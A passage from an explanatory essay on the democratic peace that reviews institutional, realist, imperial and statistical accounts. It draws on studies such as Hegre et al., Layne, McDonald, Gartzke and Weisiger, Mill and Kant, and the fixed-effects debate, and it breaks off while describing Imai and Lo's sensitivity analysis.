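Most scholars in this debate treat democratic institutions together, with elections as the main source of restraint. Hegre, Bernhard and Teorell (2018), in *Reassessing the Democratic Peace*, used V-Dem data to separate the institutions' effects on disputes between states that killed at least one person. They studied 173 countries from 1900 to 2010 and compared competitive elections, legislatures that can investigate the executive, independent courts, free media, and participation in civil society organizations such as unions and advocacy groups.

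When the researchers tested these five restraints one at a time, each was associated with a lower risk of fatal disputes between two states that both scored highly on it. When they tested all five together, elections had no detectable effect of their own, free media lost most of their effect, and civil society kept the most. Legislatures and courts also kept an effect, which was statistically significant when the researchers combined them into one measure. The extent of the right to vote made no separate difference.

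Hegre and colleagues suggest that elections restrain leaders less than legislatures, courts and civil society do, because elections come only every few years. Legislatures and courts can check a leader at any time. Civil society groups can protest, sue, publicize what the government is doing, and raise the audience costs of backing down from a public threat.

The finding fits poorly with the selectorate model, in which elections matter because they enlarge the winning coalition. It fits better with Kant's idea of a republic, because that idea included the separation of powers.

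The study does not show that elections are unimportant. Its five measures tend to rise and fall together, with correlations of at least 0.77 in 2010, so their effects are hard to tell apart. It also estimates only direct effects, and elections could reduce conflict indirectly by strengthening the other restraints. Politicians who might lose the next election have a reason to support independent courts that would protect them in opposition, and competitive elections help to protect the freedoms that civil society needs.

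The results are less encouraging for weak non-democracies. Let x be the stronger state's score on one of the five measures and y the weaker state's score. The researchers estimated

log odds of a fatal dispute = b₁x + b₂y + b₃xy + other factors.

A one-unit increase in x changes the log odds by b₁ + b₃y. For elections, b₁ was positive and b₃ was negative, and the other measures followed a similar pattern. An increase in the stronger state's score therefore raises the risk when y is zero, because only b₁ remains, but reduces it when y is high enough for b₃y to outweigh b₁. So when a weak state's leaders were not accountable at all, a strong state was more likely to have a fatal dispute with it if the strong state's own leaders were more accountable. The estimates do not show which side attacked.

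Non-democracies also differed from each other. In the model with elections alone, North Korea and Myanmar had an equally high risk of conflict with democracies in 2010. In the model with all five restraints, North Korea's risk of a fatal dispute with Britain was more than twice Myanmar's.

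## The power view that alliances and American dominance kept the peace

The power account explains peace among democracies by their shared enemies and the stronger states around them, whereas the liberal and institutional accounts explain it by causes inside democracies. It comes from realism, the theory that states have no government above them, must provide for their own safety, and so respond mainly to threats and to each other's strength. On this view, democracies' wars against weaker states need no special explanation, since strong states of every kind have attacked weak ones. A weak democracy should also be no safer than a weak dictatorship unless another state protects it.

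### Four crises that stopped short of war

Christopher Layne's *Kant or Cant* (1994) examines four crises in which two democracies came close to fighting. Layne reasoned that if shared democracy kept the peace, the public on both sides should have opposed war, and leaders should have avoided threats and looked for a compromise. If power kept the peace, leaders should have made threats and prepared to fight until the side with the worse prospects gave way.

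The first crisis began in November 1861, seven months into the American Civil War, when a United States warship stopped a British mail steamer, the *Trent*, and seized two Confederate envoys bound for Europe. Northern newspapers celebrated, and the House of Representatives thanked the captain. The British cabinet demanded the envoys' release and an apology, and told its minister in Washington to leave if he had no satisfactory answer within seven days. Britain also sent about 11,000 troops to Canada, strengthened its fleet in the western Atlantic and stopped exports of saltpeter, which the Union needed for gunpowder. France took Britain's side. Abraham Lincoln's cabinet met on Christmas Day and the next day and agreed to let the envoys go.

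Layne found little sign of democratic goodwill on either side. British leaders were ready to fight, and the Union backed down because a war with Britain would have broken its blockade of the South and might have made it lose the Civil War. He found the same pattern in the other three crises.

| Crisis | The dispute | Who gave way | Layne's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trent* affair, 1861 | Britain demanded the release of the envoys | United States | It could not fight Britain and the Confederacy at once |
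| Venezuela, 1895–96 | The United States insisted on arbitration of Venezuela's border with British Guiana | Britain | It had rivals in Europe and could not spare the forces |
| Fashoda, 1898 | Britain demanded that a small French expedition leave the upper Nile | France | It had the weaker navy and far fewer troops on the spot |
| Ruhr, 1923 | France and Belgium occupied a German industrial region to collect reparations | Germany | It had too small an army to resist |

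The Ruhr is the most damaging case for the liberal account, because France sent an army into another democracy and Germany's weakness was enough to prevent a war. The other three cases are more ambiguous. Owen also studied both Anglo-American crises and gave much more weight to what liberals in each country thought of the other. In 1861 the British softened their demand so that Washington could say the captain had acted without orders. This suggests that they wanted more than to win, but their aim may have been to avoid an expensive war.

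Layne's cases show that power can explain why a crisis between democracies ended peacefully. To show that democracy made no difference, he would also have needed to count how many crises with a similar balance of strength, but with an autocracy on one side, ended in war. Britain and the United States also may not have been democratic enough in 1861 to belong in the test. Ray has suggested counting a state as democratic only if at least half of its adults may vote, and neither country came near that. But that threshold also removes most of the nineteenth-century evidence for the democratic peace.

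### The record before and after 1945

If common enemies produced the peace, it should be strongest when democracies had the most to fear from other states. Farber and Gowa (1995), in *Common Interests or Common Polities?*, compared the periods before 1914, between the world wars, and after 1945. Pairs of democracies had a lower rate of disputes than other pairs of states only after 1945. In the two earlier periods, they went to war at the same rate as other pairs, and before 1914 they had more disputes short of war than non-democracies did. Farber and Gowa used alliances as a sign of common interests and found that alliance patterns fitted dispute patterns in two of the three periods.

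Farber and Gowa later weakened their claim about minor disputes, describing them in the 1997 version of their paper as only marginally more likely between democracies before World War I. Gowa extended the argument in *Ballots and Bullets* (1999), which covers the years up to 1980. According to its publisher, Princeton University Press, Gowa concludes that there is no reason to expect a democratic peace to survive the end of the Cold War.

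The finding about wars before 1914 is weaker than it sounds because there were so few democracies. At a rate of one war per thousand dyad-years, ten democracies would have to stay at peace with each other for about 67 years before the probability of seeing no wars by chance fell to 5 percent. A real democratic peace could therefore have existed in the nineteenth century without reaching statistical significance. In *Permanent Friends?*, Gartzke and Weisiger (2012), who are themselves critics of the standard view, similarly note that the estimated effect of democracy in that century is large but very uncertain.

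Oneal and Russett divided the years differently and reached a different conclusion. *The Kantian Peace*, which covers 1885 to 1992, found that democracy and trade reduced disputes both after the Cold War and for many decades before it. The two sides disagree least about the early nineteenth century, because Oneal and Russett's data begin almost seventy years after the usual starting date of 1816 and there is very little to measure in that early period.

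### Which came first, the alliance or the democracy?

One way to test the common-enemy argument is to hold alliances constant. Ray lists several studies that did so, and in all of them pairs of democracies still had less conflict. The regressions in Gartzke and Weisiger also fit the argument poorly. Once the model included distance, relative strength and form of government, an alliance had no detectable effect on whether two states got into a dispute.

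How much these results prove depends on why the alliances formed. If democracies ally with each other because they trust each other, alliances are one way democracy produces peace, and studies that hold alliances constant understate democracy's effect. There is evidence that democracies are more likely to ally with each other. But Gartzke and Weisiger also cite work by Douglas Gibler and Scott Wolford, who argued that states tend to become democratic after they join an alliance with democracies. In that case security came first, and the alliance is a confounder, as trade and settled borders may also be.

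Ray also asked why a common enemy did not keep the peace among the communist states during the Cold War. They faced a coalition that was richer and by most measures stronger. Yet the Soviet Union invaded Hungary and Czechoslovakia and had serious border clashes with China. Vietnam occupied most of Cambodia, and China attacked Vietnam in response. Anti-communism also did not prevent El Salvador from fighting Honduras in 1969, Turkey from fighting Greece over Cyprus in 1974, or Britain from fighting Argentina in 1982. In each of these last three wars, at least one side was undemocratic.

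Three wars are a small sample, but they are relevant because they show what happened when states that were not both democracies had a common enemy. The communist cases are weaker evidence. China had broken with the Soviet Union years before the two clashed, and Cambodia's government sided with China against Vietnam. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary and Czechoslovakia to regain control of its client states, as another version of the power account would predict of a great power.

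### Great powers that create both the regimes and the peace

In another version of the power view, the strongest state in a region keeps the peace. Rosato argued in 2003 that the democratic peace was mostly a feature of the Americas and Western Europe after World War II. The United States dominated both regions and wanted them to be peaceful. It stationed troops in Europe, which made it hard for its allies to fight each other or even run fully independent foreign policies.

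Patrick McDonald's *Great Powers, Hierarchy, and Endogenous Regimes* (2015) turns this into a general theory about hierarchies, arrangements in which weaker states give a great power some control over their policies, usually in exchange for protection. After a major war, the winners create new states, decide which states belong to which hierarchy, and influence how the members are governed. After 1945 the United States helped to make West Germany and Japan democratic, and the Soviet Union installed communist governments in Poland and Hungary. Each great power then discouraged its clients from fighting each other. States in the same hierarchy therefore had similar governments and stayed at peace, but neither caused the other.

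An example with invented numbers shows how strong the illusion could be. Suppose a great power protects ten states, nine of them democratic, and prevents all war among them. Ten other states, one of them democratic, have no protector. Any pair with at least one unprotected state has a 10 percent chance of war over some period, whatever kind of government each state has.

| Pairs of states | Number | Both protected | Average chance of war |
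|---|---|---|---|
| Two democracies | 45 | 36 | 2.0% |
| All other pairs | 145 | 9 | 9.4% |

Democracies would appear almost five times as peaceful toward each other, even though democracy had no effect. A researcher could find the mistake by comparing only pairs of countries with the same protection. McDonald ran similar tests and reported that the link between democracy and peace varied greatly between great-power orders and no longer held after changes to the standard research design. He concluded that the link was spurious.

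Some findings about autocracies support him. Gartzke and Weisiger review studies in which autocracies of the same type, such as two military juntas or two one-party states, had fewer conflicts with each other, though the effect was smaller than for democracies. One study found that industrialized socialist countries were even more peaceful among themselves than democracies. Soviet control can explain that finding, but theories about elections and a free press cannot.

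The theory has more trouble with wars inside the American sphere. El Salvador and Honduras fought each other within reach of American power, and Greece and Turkey fought although both belonged to NATO, the American-led military alliance. American power did not prevent these wars, so it was probably not the only reason democracies in the same sphere stayed at peace. Britain, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries also became democratic without an American occupation. Where the United States did choose the form of government, its choice of democracy still needs explaining. If American leaders made that choice because they expected democracies to be safer partners, the liberal account is still part of the explanation, at an earlier step.

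In McDonald's theory, the treatment of weaker non-democracies depends on their place in a great power's hierarchy. A dictatorship under American protection could be safer than an elected government that tried to leave it. Protected states give up some independence, and the great power decides how much.

### Whether shared democracy binds less as it spreads

Gartzke and Weisiger start from the idea that people and states form groups against outsiders. When democracies were rare and surrounded by powerful autocracies, they had good reason to overlook their differences. As democracies become common, whether a state is a democracy becomes a weaker guide to who its friends are, and other disagreements matter more.

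They illustrated this with a computer simulation of 50 states, each labelled a "democracy" or an "autocracy" and given a position on a second issue, such as economic policy. The labels had no effect on how a state governed itself or made decisions. Each state preferred others to be like it, but cared less about the label as its own label became more common. In every round, one state could conquer another and replace its regime. The simulation produced a democratic peace as long as democracies were a minority. When 3 to 46 percent of the states were democracies, the range in the historical record, conflict occurred in 0.57 percent of interactions between two democracies, 0.83 percent between two autocracies and 3.7 percent between a democracy and an autocracy. Over the full range from no democracies to all democracies, the rates for two democracies and two autocracies were almost identical.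 Group membership alone can therefore produce a peace like the real one, though the simulation cannot show that this is what happened.

For the historical test they used 634,684 dyad-years between 1816 and 2000. Let D be the gap between two states' democracy scores, from 0 to 10, and S the share of the world's states that are democracies. Their estimate was

log odds of a dispute = 0.255D + 1.704S − 0.513DS + other factors.

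Each extra point of difference between two states' democracy scores adds 0.255 − 0.513S to the log odds of a dispute, where S is the share of states that are democracies. Differences therefore matter less as democracies become more common. When 3 percent of states were democracies, the odds of a dispute between a full democracy and a full autocracy were about eleven times the odds between two full autocracies. At 46 percent, they were only about 1.2 times as high.

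For two full democracies D is zero, so the change in their risk of a dispute depends on 1.704S. Gartzke and Weisiger report that this risk almost tripled as democracies spread, although the coefficients imply that it roughly doubled. It reached about 0.06 percent a year, barely below the 0.07 percent for a full democracy and a full autocracy. Most of these disputes fall short of war. The result is also fragile, because the coefficient on S was no longer significant when the researchers added the calendar year to the model, though the coefficient on DS still was. The evidence that democracies and autocracies now clash less is therefore stronger than the evidence that democracies clash more with each other. Gartzke and Weisiger suggest that autocracies have less incentive to provoke democracies as democracies become more powerful. If so, weak autocracies may have become safer by giving in to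 democracies.

In 2013 Allan Dafoe, John Oneal and Bruce Russett published a reanalysis that reached the opposite conclusion. According to Poliscidata's *Democratic Peace Holds After Correcting Data and Imputation Errors*, they found data errors, as well as tests that did not directly address the question Gartzke and Weisiger had asked. In their corrected analysis, pairs of democracies became more peaceful as the share of democracies grew after 1816. Oneal and Russett had defended the democratic peace for years, so neither team was neutral. Still, a trend that reverses when other specialists correct the data is weak evidence that the peace will fade.

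### If American protection ended

The Cold War's end was a partial test of the power view. Democracies lost their main common enemy when the Soviet Union collapsed, but they still did not start fighting each other, which counts against the common-enemy version. The main disputed exception is the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan. The evidence is less clear for disputes short of war. Gartzke and Weisiger cite two studies, one of them by Gowa, that found a weaker democratic peace after the Cold War. The dominance version was barely tested, because American troops stayed in Europe and NATO grew. In 1990 the realist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would become more prone to war if both superpowers left, but only the Soviet Union did.

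An American withdrawal would distinguish between these accounts better. Liberals expect France and Germany to stay at peace because each sees the other's government as legitimate, and they expect democracies to build new alliances with each other. If American dominance kept the peace, old rivalries should return once the United States no longer restrains them. Governments would begin to plan for war against neighbors they now ignore, and in McDonald's theory some might also become less democratic without the power that had supported their institutions. If a common enemy kept the peace, European democracies should stay together for as long as Russia threatens them. Gartzke and Weisiger's argument even implies that they would draw closer if autocracies became stronger. The selectorate model gives the most reason to worry about unequal pairs, in which a large democracy could press a small one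 that no longer had a protector.

Analysts began to discuss withdrawal as a real possibility after the American attack on Venezuela in January 2026 and the threats to annex Greenland. Bronwen Maddox, director of the London research institute Chatham House, says in its commentary collection *Greenland, Venezuela, Iran* (2026) that these events "mark the end of the Western alliance". In the same collection, Grégoire Roos expects the European Union to hurry toward military and political independence even though President Trump stepped back from a confrontation over Greenland. Another contributor describes the European Union and India moving closer while both face American tariffs. Heather Hurlburt sees the allies' muted response to the attack on Venezuela as a sign that they still want to avoid a confrontation with Washington.

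Liberals and realists could both explain these reactions. Democracies are turning to each other, as liberals expect. But they also face Russia and an unpredictable United States, and realists expect threatened states to ally whatever their form of government. The allies' caution toward Washington fits Layne's crises, in which the side with the worse prospects gave way. While Russia remains a threat, continued peace in Europe would therefore be only modest evidence for the liberal account. A war between two European democracies after the Americans had left would be much stronger evidence against it.

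## The imperial view that liberal states made peace with equals and ruled the rest

Supporters of the imperial view agree with realists that strong states have usually coerced weak ones, but argue that liberal ideas shaped whom liberal states treated as equals and whom they ruled. On this view, colonial conquest followed from liberal principles as many people then understood them, and helped build the states that now keep peace with each other.

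### Mill's two sets of rules

The liberal English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave one of the clearest defenses of this division in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), an essay on when one country may use force in another's affairs. Mill had worked until 1858 for the East India Company, which governed British India.

Mill set strict rules for relations among "civilized" nations, such as those of Christian Europe. No country may annex another unless the people of the annexed country freely choose to join. No country may start a war for its own interests, except to prevent an obviously impending wrong. A free country should almost never send troops to help another people overthrow its rulers. Mill thought the only test of a people's readiness for free institutions is whether enough of them will "brave labour and danger" to win them. If they will not, he argued, some general or group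 of conspirators will soon take away any freedom that outsiders win for them.

Mill allowed exceptions, such as letting neighbors impose a compromise in a long, evenly balanced civil war. He also thought a free country may help a people that foreign troops are holding down, because those troops have already upset the contest that would have tested the people's commitment. His example was Hungary, whose revolt against Austria seemed likely to succeed in 1849 until Russia sent an army to crush it. Mill thought Britain and France should have warned Russia to stay out.

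None of these rules protected the peoples Mill called "barbarians". He gives two main reasons in the full text, in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXI* (1984). First, rules between nations depend on both sides keeping them, and he did not believe that barbarians would. Second, he thought independence helped an advanced people to develop but usually held a barbarous one back, so foreign rule would probably do it good. Such peoples had "no rights as a nation" except to treatment that would prepare them to become one as soon as possible. Ordinary morality between individuals still applied, so Mill could condemn cruelty in Algeria or India, but he had no objection in principle to the conquest.

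Mill justified annexation in India with an argument that began with self-defense, each step justifying the next. Britain feared the Indian states around its territory, though it was strong enough to defeat them, and did not feel secure until it had destroyed their military power. Their rulers then depended on British troops, and once those troops protected them from both invasion and revolt, many became oppressive or lost control of their countries. Mill argued that Britain had caused this misrule and so had a duty to end it. He therefore described the 1856 annexation of Oude, a kingdom in northern India, as the long-overdue performance of "an imperative duty".

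Neither of Mill's reasons fits Oude well. Britain complained that Oude's rulers had ignored a treaty for fifty years, a complaint that makes sense only if Oude could take on obligations like any other state. Oude also became a center of the Indian rebellion of 1857, whose fighters faced at least as much danger as the Hungarians. Mill could have answered that many of them wanted their old rulers back, not free institutions. But his essay gives no test for telling a barbarous people from a civilized one, and in practice the empires that gained from the distinction decided how to apply it.

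### The coercion that war counts leave out

In *The Imperial Peace*, Laffey and Barkawi (1999) object that researchers on the democratic peace treat "democracy", "war" and the sovereign state as fixed, although all three have changed over time. These researchers usually identify a zone of peace among democracies and a zone of war elsewhere, as if each had developed separately. Laffey and Barkawi argue that relations between the two zones shaped both.

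Oude shows how much a count of wars can miss. Even a count that included colonial wars would leave out the annexation, because Britain took over the kingdom without a war. It would include the rebellion a year later, but not the fifty years in which British troops kept Oude's rulers in power.

Democracy scores largely ignore how an empire governs its colonies. In 1900 Britain's empire had about 400 million people, roughly nine in ten of whom lived outside Britain, most under governments they had not elected. If researchers scored whole empires instead, the peace between Britain and France before 1914 would count as peace between two non-democracies. The theory would lose much of its early evidence but keep the evidence from the decades since the colonies became independent.

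Those decades also provide a test of the stronger claim that peace among liberal states depended on coercion elsewhere. Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands lost most of their empires in the thirty years after 1945, and they stayed at peace with each other. Norway and Switzerland had no colonial empires to lose. Defenders of the imperial view can reply that the United States took over keeping order, through client armies and covert interventions, and that small democracies benefited. But unless they say what change outside the peaceful zone would endanger the peace inside it, no event could count against their claim. The case against using interstate wars to measure how liberal states treat everyone else is much stronger, and it does not depend on the causal claim.

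### Wars in the name of humanity

In *From Democratic Peace to Democratic War?*, the German researchers Geis, Brock and Müller (2007) make a narrower argument about recent wars. They use "democratic war" to mean a democracy's use of force, not a war between democracies. Narrowly, the term covers force that bypasses the collective authorization the United Nations Charter requires or stretches the right of self-defense. Broadly, it covers force that democracies use for reasons other states do not have. Democracies usually intervene in conflicts that have already begun, and they aim to enforce an order based on universal values, not to take territory. They say they are stopping genocide, protecting human rights or restoring the rule of law.

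Geis, Müller and Schörnig argue in *The Militant Face of Democracy* that the norms behind the democratic peace can also make democracies prone to war. As in Doyle's account, liberals facing a dictatorship must choose between respecting its independence and protecting its people, and they disagree about which should take priority.

No one has settled how badly a government must behave before outsiders may use force. Geis, Brock and Müller ask why Western states intervened in Somalia but not Congo, and in Kosovo but not Myanmar. They conclude that norms this vague leave the decision to whichever states are able and willing to act. A weak state therefore cannot know in advance what would keep it safe from intervention.

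Other scholars blame democracies' wars on a shortage of democracy. Geis and Wagner (2010), in *How far is it from Königsberg to Kandahar?*, cite David Forsythe's argument that American covert action against elected governments was possible only because officials decided on it in secret. Ernst-Otto Czempiel similarly saw the Vietnam War as a failure of democratic control. If they are right, open debate and stronger parliaments should make democracies more peaceful toward everyone. But a well-informed public might still choose war if liberal values can themselves justify it. Geis and Wagner point to cases in which Reiter and Stam found majority support for war when the country faced no imminent danger.

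Even the wars that best fit the argument had motives other than values. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without authorization from the UN Security Council. Its governments appealed to human rights, but they also said they wanted to keep the region stable and prevent more refugees from arriving. Geis and Wagner report that Western governments' public justifications since 1990 always mixed liberal aims with national interests. These justifications are much better evidence of what leaders thought would persuade the public than of why they went to war.

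Democracies also differ greatly in how often they fight. Geis, Brock and Müller doubt that power alone explains this, since being able to fight a war easily is not a reason to fight one. They look instead to national self-images: the United States as a guardian of liberty, former colonial powers as countries used to acting abroad, and Germany and Japan as "civilian powers" after their defeat in 1945. Yet Germany joined the bombing over Kosovo and four years later refused to join the invasion of Iraq. If the same values and self-image can justify either decision, they can be used to explain a decision afterwards but not to predict it. Testing this explanation would require measuring a country's self-image before a crisis and using it to predict what the country will do.

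### What was specifically liberal about conquest?

Autocracies conquered on a vast scale too, and democratic Athens ruled weaker cities long before anyone had a liberal theory of civilization. Mill's reasoning was not unique to liberals. In 1864 the Russian foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, defended his country's advance into Central Asia by arguing that any civilized state with unsettled nomads on its border had to subdue them. He cited the Americans, the French in Algeria and the British in India as precedents. Autocrats can also use humanitarian language, as Vladimir Putin did when he said that Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 to protect people from genocide.

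Mill's version, unlike Gorchakov's, included the promise that foreign rule should prepare people to govern themselves. Colonized people could use that promise against the empire. The Indian nationalist Dadabhai Naoroji called the way Britain governed India "un-British" because it violated principles the British claimed as their own.

The imperial view also differs from the liberal account in its predictions about who is safe. Doyle's liberals ask whether a government rests on consent, while Mill asked whether a people counted among the civilized nations, which in 1859 included autocratic Austria and Russia. The two standards often lead to the same result, but they differ in two cases.

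| Kind of state | Liberal account | Imperial view |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy inside the circle | Liberals distrust it and doubt its right to independence | Liberals accept that conquering it would be wrong |
| Elected government outside the circle | Liberals respect it if they recognize it as free | Liberals may still coerce it |

Japan's history fits the imperial view fairly well. Western powers had imposed treaties that exempted their citizens from Japanese courts. Japan ended that exemption in 1899 and became Britain's ally in 1902. Its standing among the great powers had changed, although its government still did not answer to voters. But Japan had also built a modern army and defeated China in 1895, so realists can explain its new status just as easily.

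The Boer republics are harder to explain. Mill's rules should have protected them, since their white male citizens were Christians of European descent who elected their own governments, yet Britain annexed both in 1900. A liberal can reply that the republics denied the vote to most of their inhabitants, but so did the British Empire. The covert overthrow of elected governments during the Cold War offers more evidence on the second row of the table. Survey experiments can test whether racial perceptions affect whom voters are willing to attack.

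### Liberals who opposed empire

Kant had rejected most of Mill's argument more than sixty years earlier. Bowersox, in *Kant's critique of slavery and colonialism (1795)*, reprints the passage of "Perpetual Peace" in which Kant accused Europeans of treating a visit to a foreign country as the same as conquering it. They had acted as if America and parts of Africa belonged to nobody, because the inhabitants "counted as nothing". In India they had brought in soldiers under the pretext of opening trading posts, and had then caused famine, rebellion and wars between Indian states. Kant thought Europeans had created much of the disorder in India that Mill later treated as a reason for British rule. He praised China and Japan for restricting European visitors.

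Kant also connected violence overseas with relations inside Europe. He wrote that the Caribbean sugar islands, with their "most shocking and complete slavery", made no real profit and served mainly to train sailors for European wars. Laffey and Barkawi also see a connection, but Kant thought empire contributed to war among European states, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it supported peace among them.

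Mill's contemporary Richard Cobden, a British campaigner for free trade, opposed intervention more strictly than Mill did. In *Nonintervention*, he argued that no state may interfere by force in another's domestic affairs without its consent, "even to confer a benefit on it". He too sympathized with the Hungarians, but thought making this rule part of international law would help them most.

Kant's earlier views make it harder to cite him as a critic of empire. Kleingeld (2014), in *Kant's Second Thoughts on Colonialism*, shows that he defended colonial rule until the early 1790s. Lecture notes, probably from 1782, record him saying that Indians would be happier under a European sovereign. In a 1784 essay, he imagined history leading to an international federation and predicted that Europe would probably one day give laws to the rest of the world. He justified European rule with a racial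 hierarchy in which only white people were fully capable of governing themselves. As late as 1792, he told students that the number of enslaved people on the sugar islands was the "proper standard of wealth" there.

Kleingeld thinks Kant gave up his defense of colonialism as he developed a more egalitarian political philosophy. Lu-Adler (2022), in *Kant and Slavery*, denies that Kant ever became a racial egalitarian. Whoever is right, Kant's change of mind shows that a liberal can reject empire on principle. Earlier, while he believed that other peoples could not govern themselves, he could easily hope for a peaceful federation and still defend colonial rule. Mill's exemption for "barbarians" rested on a similar belief.

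Kant's later writings are also open to dispute. Although *Toward Perpetual Peace* bans forcible interference in other states, *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) describes an "unjust enemy", a state whose conduct would make peace impossible if every state behaved the same way. According to Geis and Wagner, Michael Desch thinks Kant saw every state that was not a republic as a dangerous threat, which would make a weak autocracy a possible target because of how it is governed. Harald Müller thinks Kant left liberal states to judge which states were unjust enemies, so a weak autocracy's safety would depend on how stronger states judged it. John MacMillan and Oliver Eberl find a case for restraint in Kant.

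## Does the peace between democracies survive statistical testing?

The liberal, institutional and imperial accounts all depend on peace between democracies being more than a coincidence. Some critics argue that the lack of wars could be luck, and others that it comes from something else democracies tend to share, such as wealth or settled borders.

### Could the absence of war be luck?

In 1994 the political scientist David Spiro argued that wars and democracies had both been so rare for most of the past two centuries that chance could explain why democracies did not fight each other. He tested the record one year at a time and found that, in most years, the number of wars between democracies was no lower than expected by chance.

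Suppose a world of 40 states has 10 democracies, and 5 of its 780 pairs are at war. By the same calculation as for Babst's world wars, the expected number at war among the 45 democratic pairs is

5 × 45/780 = 0.29.

The chance of seeing none is about 74 percent, so one peaceful year shows almost nothing.

Bruce Russett replied in 1995 that testing such rare events one year at a time almost guarantees an insignificant result. A coin that lands heads twenty times in a row is almost certainly biased, although no single toss would show it. Over a hundred years like the one above, we would expect 29 cases of two democracies at war, counting each pair once for every year it is at war. If the cases were independent, the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a trillion.

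But the observations are not independent, as Spiro also objected. Suppose a typical war lasts three years and involves four pairs of countries at once. The 29 expected cases then amount to about 2.4 separate chances of war, and the probability of seeing none rises to 9 percent. Spiro was right that pooling the years exaggerates the evidence, but his test would not have detected even a perfect democratic peace.

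### Trade, borders and contracts

In 2007, Erik Gartzke proposed a "capitalist peace", in which markets rather than democracy explain why democracies rarely fight each other. Rich countries gain little by seizing land, because most of their wealth comes from skills and capital. Open financial markets also help governments judge each other's threats. If a leader keeps threatening a rival while investors pull their money out, the rival can see that the leader is serious, and the two can settle without fighting. When Gartzke added economic development, financial openness and similarity of interests to a standard regression, joint democracy no longer had a statistically significant effect on disputes.

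In *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, Dafoe (2011) traced Gartzke's result to three problems in the analysis. The sample left out observations from before 1966 and those involving certain communist countries. This removed the whole Korean War, in which several democracies fought China and North Korea. Gartzke also controlled for region, which can hide part of democracy's effect when democracies cluster in a few regions. Finally, Dafoe found a mistake in the controls for time, which researchers need because two states that have long been at peace are less likely to fight. Markets may still reduce conflict, but Gartzke's test does not show that they replace democracy as the explanation.

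Douglas Gibler argued that settled borders produce both democracy and peace. A state that fears losing territory keeps a large army and concentrates power in its leader, which makes democracy harder to establish. Once its borders are secure, it has less reason to fight its neighbors and less need for a strong ruler. In a 2007 study of neighboring states, Gibler used indirect signs of a stable border, such as the terrain along it and whether one colonial power had ruled both sides. When he controlled for these, joint democracy had no detectable effect on conflict.

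Gibler's argument is plausible for neighbors, who fight most wars. But it explains less about peace between distant countries, and democracy can come before settled borders. France and West Germany settled their dispute over the Saar in 1956, when both were already democracies. If shared democracy helps countries settle their borders, controlling for settled borders removes part of democracy's effect.

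Michael Mousseau gave a third explanation, based on how people earn their living. In some economies most people depend on contracts with strangers, while in others they depend on patrons, relatives or political bosses. Mousseau argued that people who depend on contracts want a government that enforces agreements impartially, and that such governments share an interest in a stable world market. He measured how much an economy depends on contracts by its spending on life insurance, which requires customers to trust that a company will pay after they die. In a 2013 study, he found that contract-based economies accounted for the democratic peace.

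That year Dafoe, Oneal and Russett reanalyzed Mousseau's data in the article where they criticized Gartzke and Weisiger. According to Poliscidata, they found a coding error in the measure of conflict and a misleading measure of joint democracy. More than 90 percent of the values for the main economic variable were also imputed (estimated by a statistical model from other information), so the test depended heavily on how good those estimates were. The three researchers ran 144 versions of the analysis, all controlling for life insurance, and still found substantial support for the democratic peace. Mousseau has continued to defend the contract explanation.

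These theories also disagree about which weak states are safe. If Gartzke is right, open markets and foreign investors give an autocracy some protection that an elected government in a closed economy lacks. Mousseau's theory implies that the peace does not cover a poor democracy based on patronage, despite its elections.

### Differences between pairs that nobody measured

Researchers can only control for causes they have thought of and measured. Norway and Sweden may be at peace because of a shared history that no dataset records. Green, Kim and Yoon (2001), in *Dirty Pool*, tried to deal with this by giving every pair of states its own baseline risk, a method known as fixed effects:

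log odds of a dispute = aᵢ + b × joint democracy + other factors,

where aᵢ is the baseline for pair i and b is the effect of democracy. The baseline absorbs everything about a pair that stays constant, so the model estimates b by comparing each pair with itself at different times. Green and colleagues used data from 1951 to 1992 and found that joint democracy no longer reduced disputes.

Beck and Katz (2001), in *Throwing Out the Baby with the Bath Water*, objected that the method had discarded most of the evidence. Of the 3,078 pairs, 2,877 never had a dispute. The model can fit the record of each of these pairs perfectly by making aᵢ extremely negative, whatever the value of b, so they have no influence on the estimate of b. That estimate depends on the other 201 pairs, and those that were always or never democratic provide no direct evidence of what happens when a pair becomes democratic.

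They compared this with a study of a gene that causes cancer. Suppose that over five years, 10 of 100 people without the gene and 50 of 100 people with the gene get cancer. The gene clearly matters. But fixed effects would drop the 140 people who stayed healthy, leaving only people with cancer, so the researchers would probably conclude that the gene makes no difference.

Green and colleagues replied that finding more democratic pairs that never fight would tell us nothing, because we do not know how likely those pairs were to fight in the first place. Beck and Katz granted that a pair might be peaceful for some unknown reason, even because both countries grow green beans. But they thought it odd to discard democracy, the only theoretical explanation available, and pointed out that the same reasoning would rule out every comparison between countries outside an experiment.

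Two of the alternatives they recommended keep the peaceful pairs in the analysis. One lets each pair's baseline risk vary at random, and the other assumes that some pairs will never fight. But the first, in its usual form, assumes that the hidden differences between pairs are unrelated to democracy, which is the point in dispute.

Fixed-effects tests are more informative over a longer period, because more pairs of states change their form of government and more of them have disputes. In *Clear and Clean*, Oneal and Russett (2001) extended the data to cover 1886 to 1992 and found that democracy reduced disputes even with fixed effects, though they had serious reservations about the method. Green and colleagues' finding of no effect therefore seems to depend heavily on the short period they studied.

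### Several pairs, one war

Standard regressions also treat observations as more independent than they are. *Dangerous Dyads Revisited* compared several corrections for year-to-year dependence and found that they gave fairly similar results.

Dependence between pairs, which arises when states enter a war in blocs, is harder to correct for. In 2018 Benjamin Campbell, Skyler Cranmer and Bruce Desmarais built a model of the whole network of conflicts, in which states tend not to fight the enemies of their enemies. Democracies often have autocratic enemies in common, so this tendency alone could keep them at peace with each other. After accounting for this tendency, the researchers found no support for the democratic peace.

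This is a more serious challenge than the fixed-effects result because it identifies a process that could create the pattern. But Doyle believes democracies share enemies because they distrust autocracies. If he is right, controlling for shared enemies hides part of democracy's effect, just as controlling for alliances can.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Critics can always suggest another hidden cause for the peace between democracies, so Imai and Lo (2021) asked in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* how strong such a cause would need to be to explain that peace.

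Their method comes from the dispute over whether smoking causes lung cancer. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might make people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues replied in 1959 that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers, and that a gene could explain this only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers.

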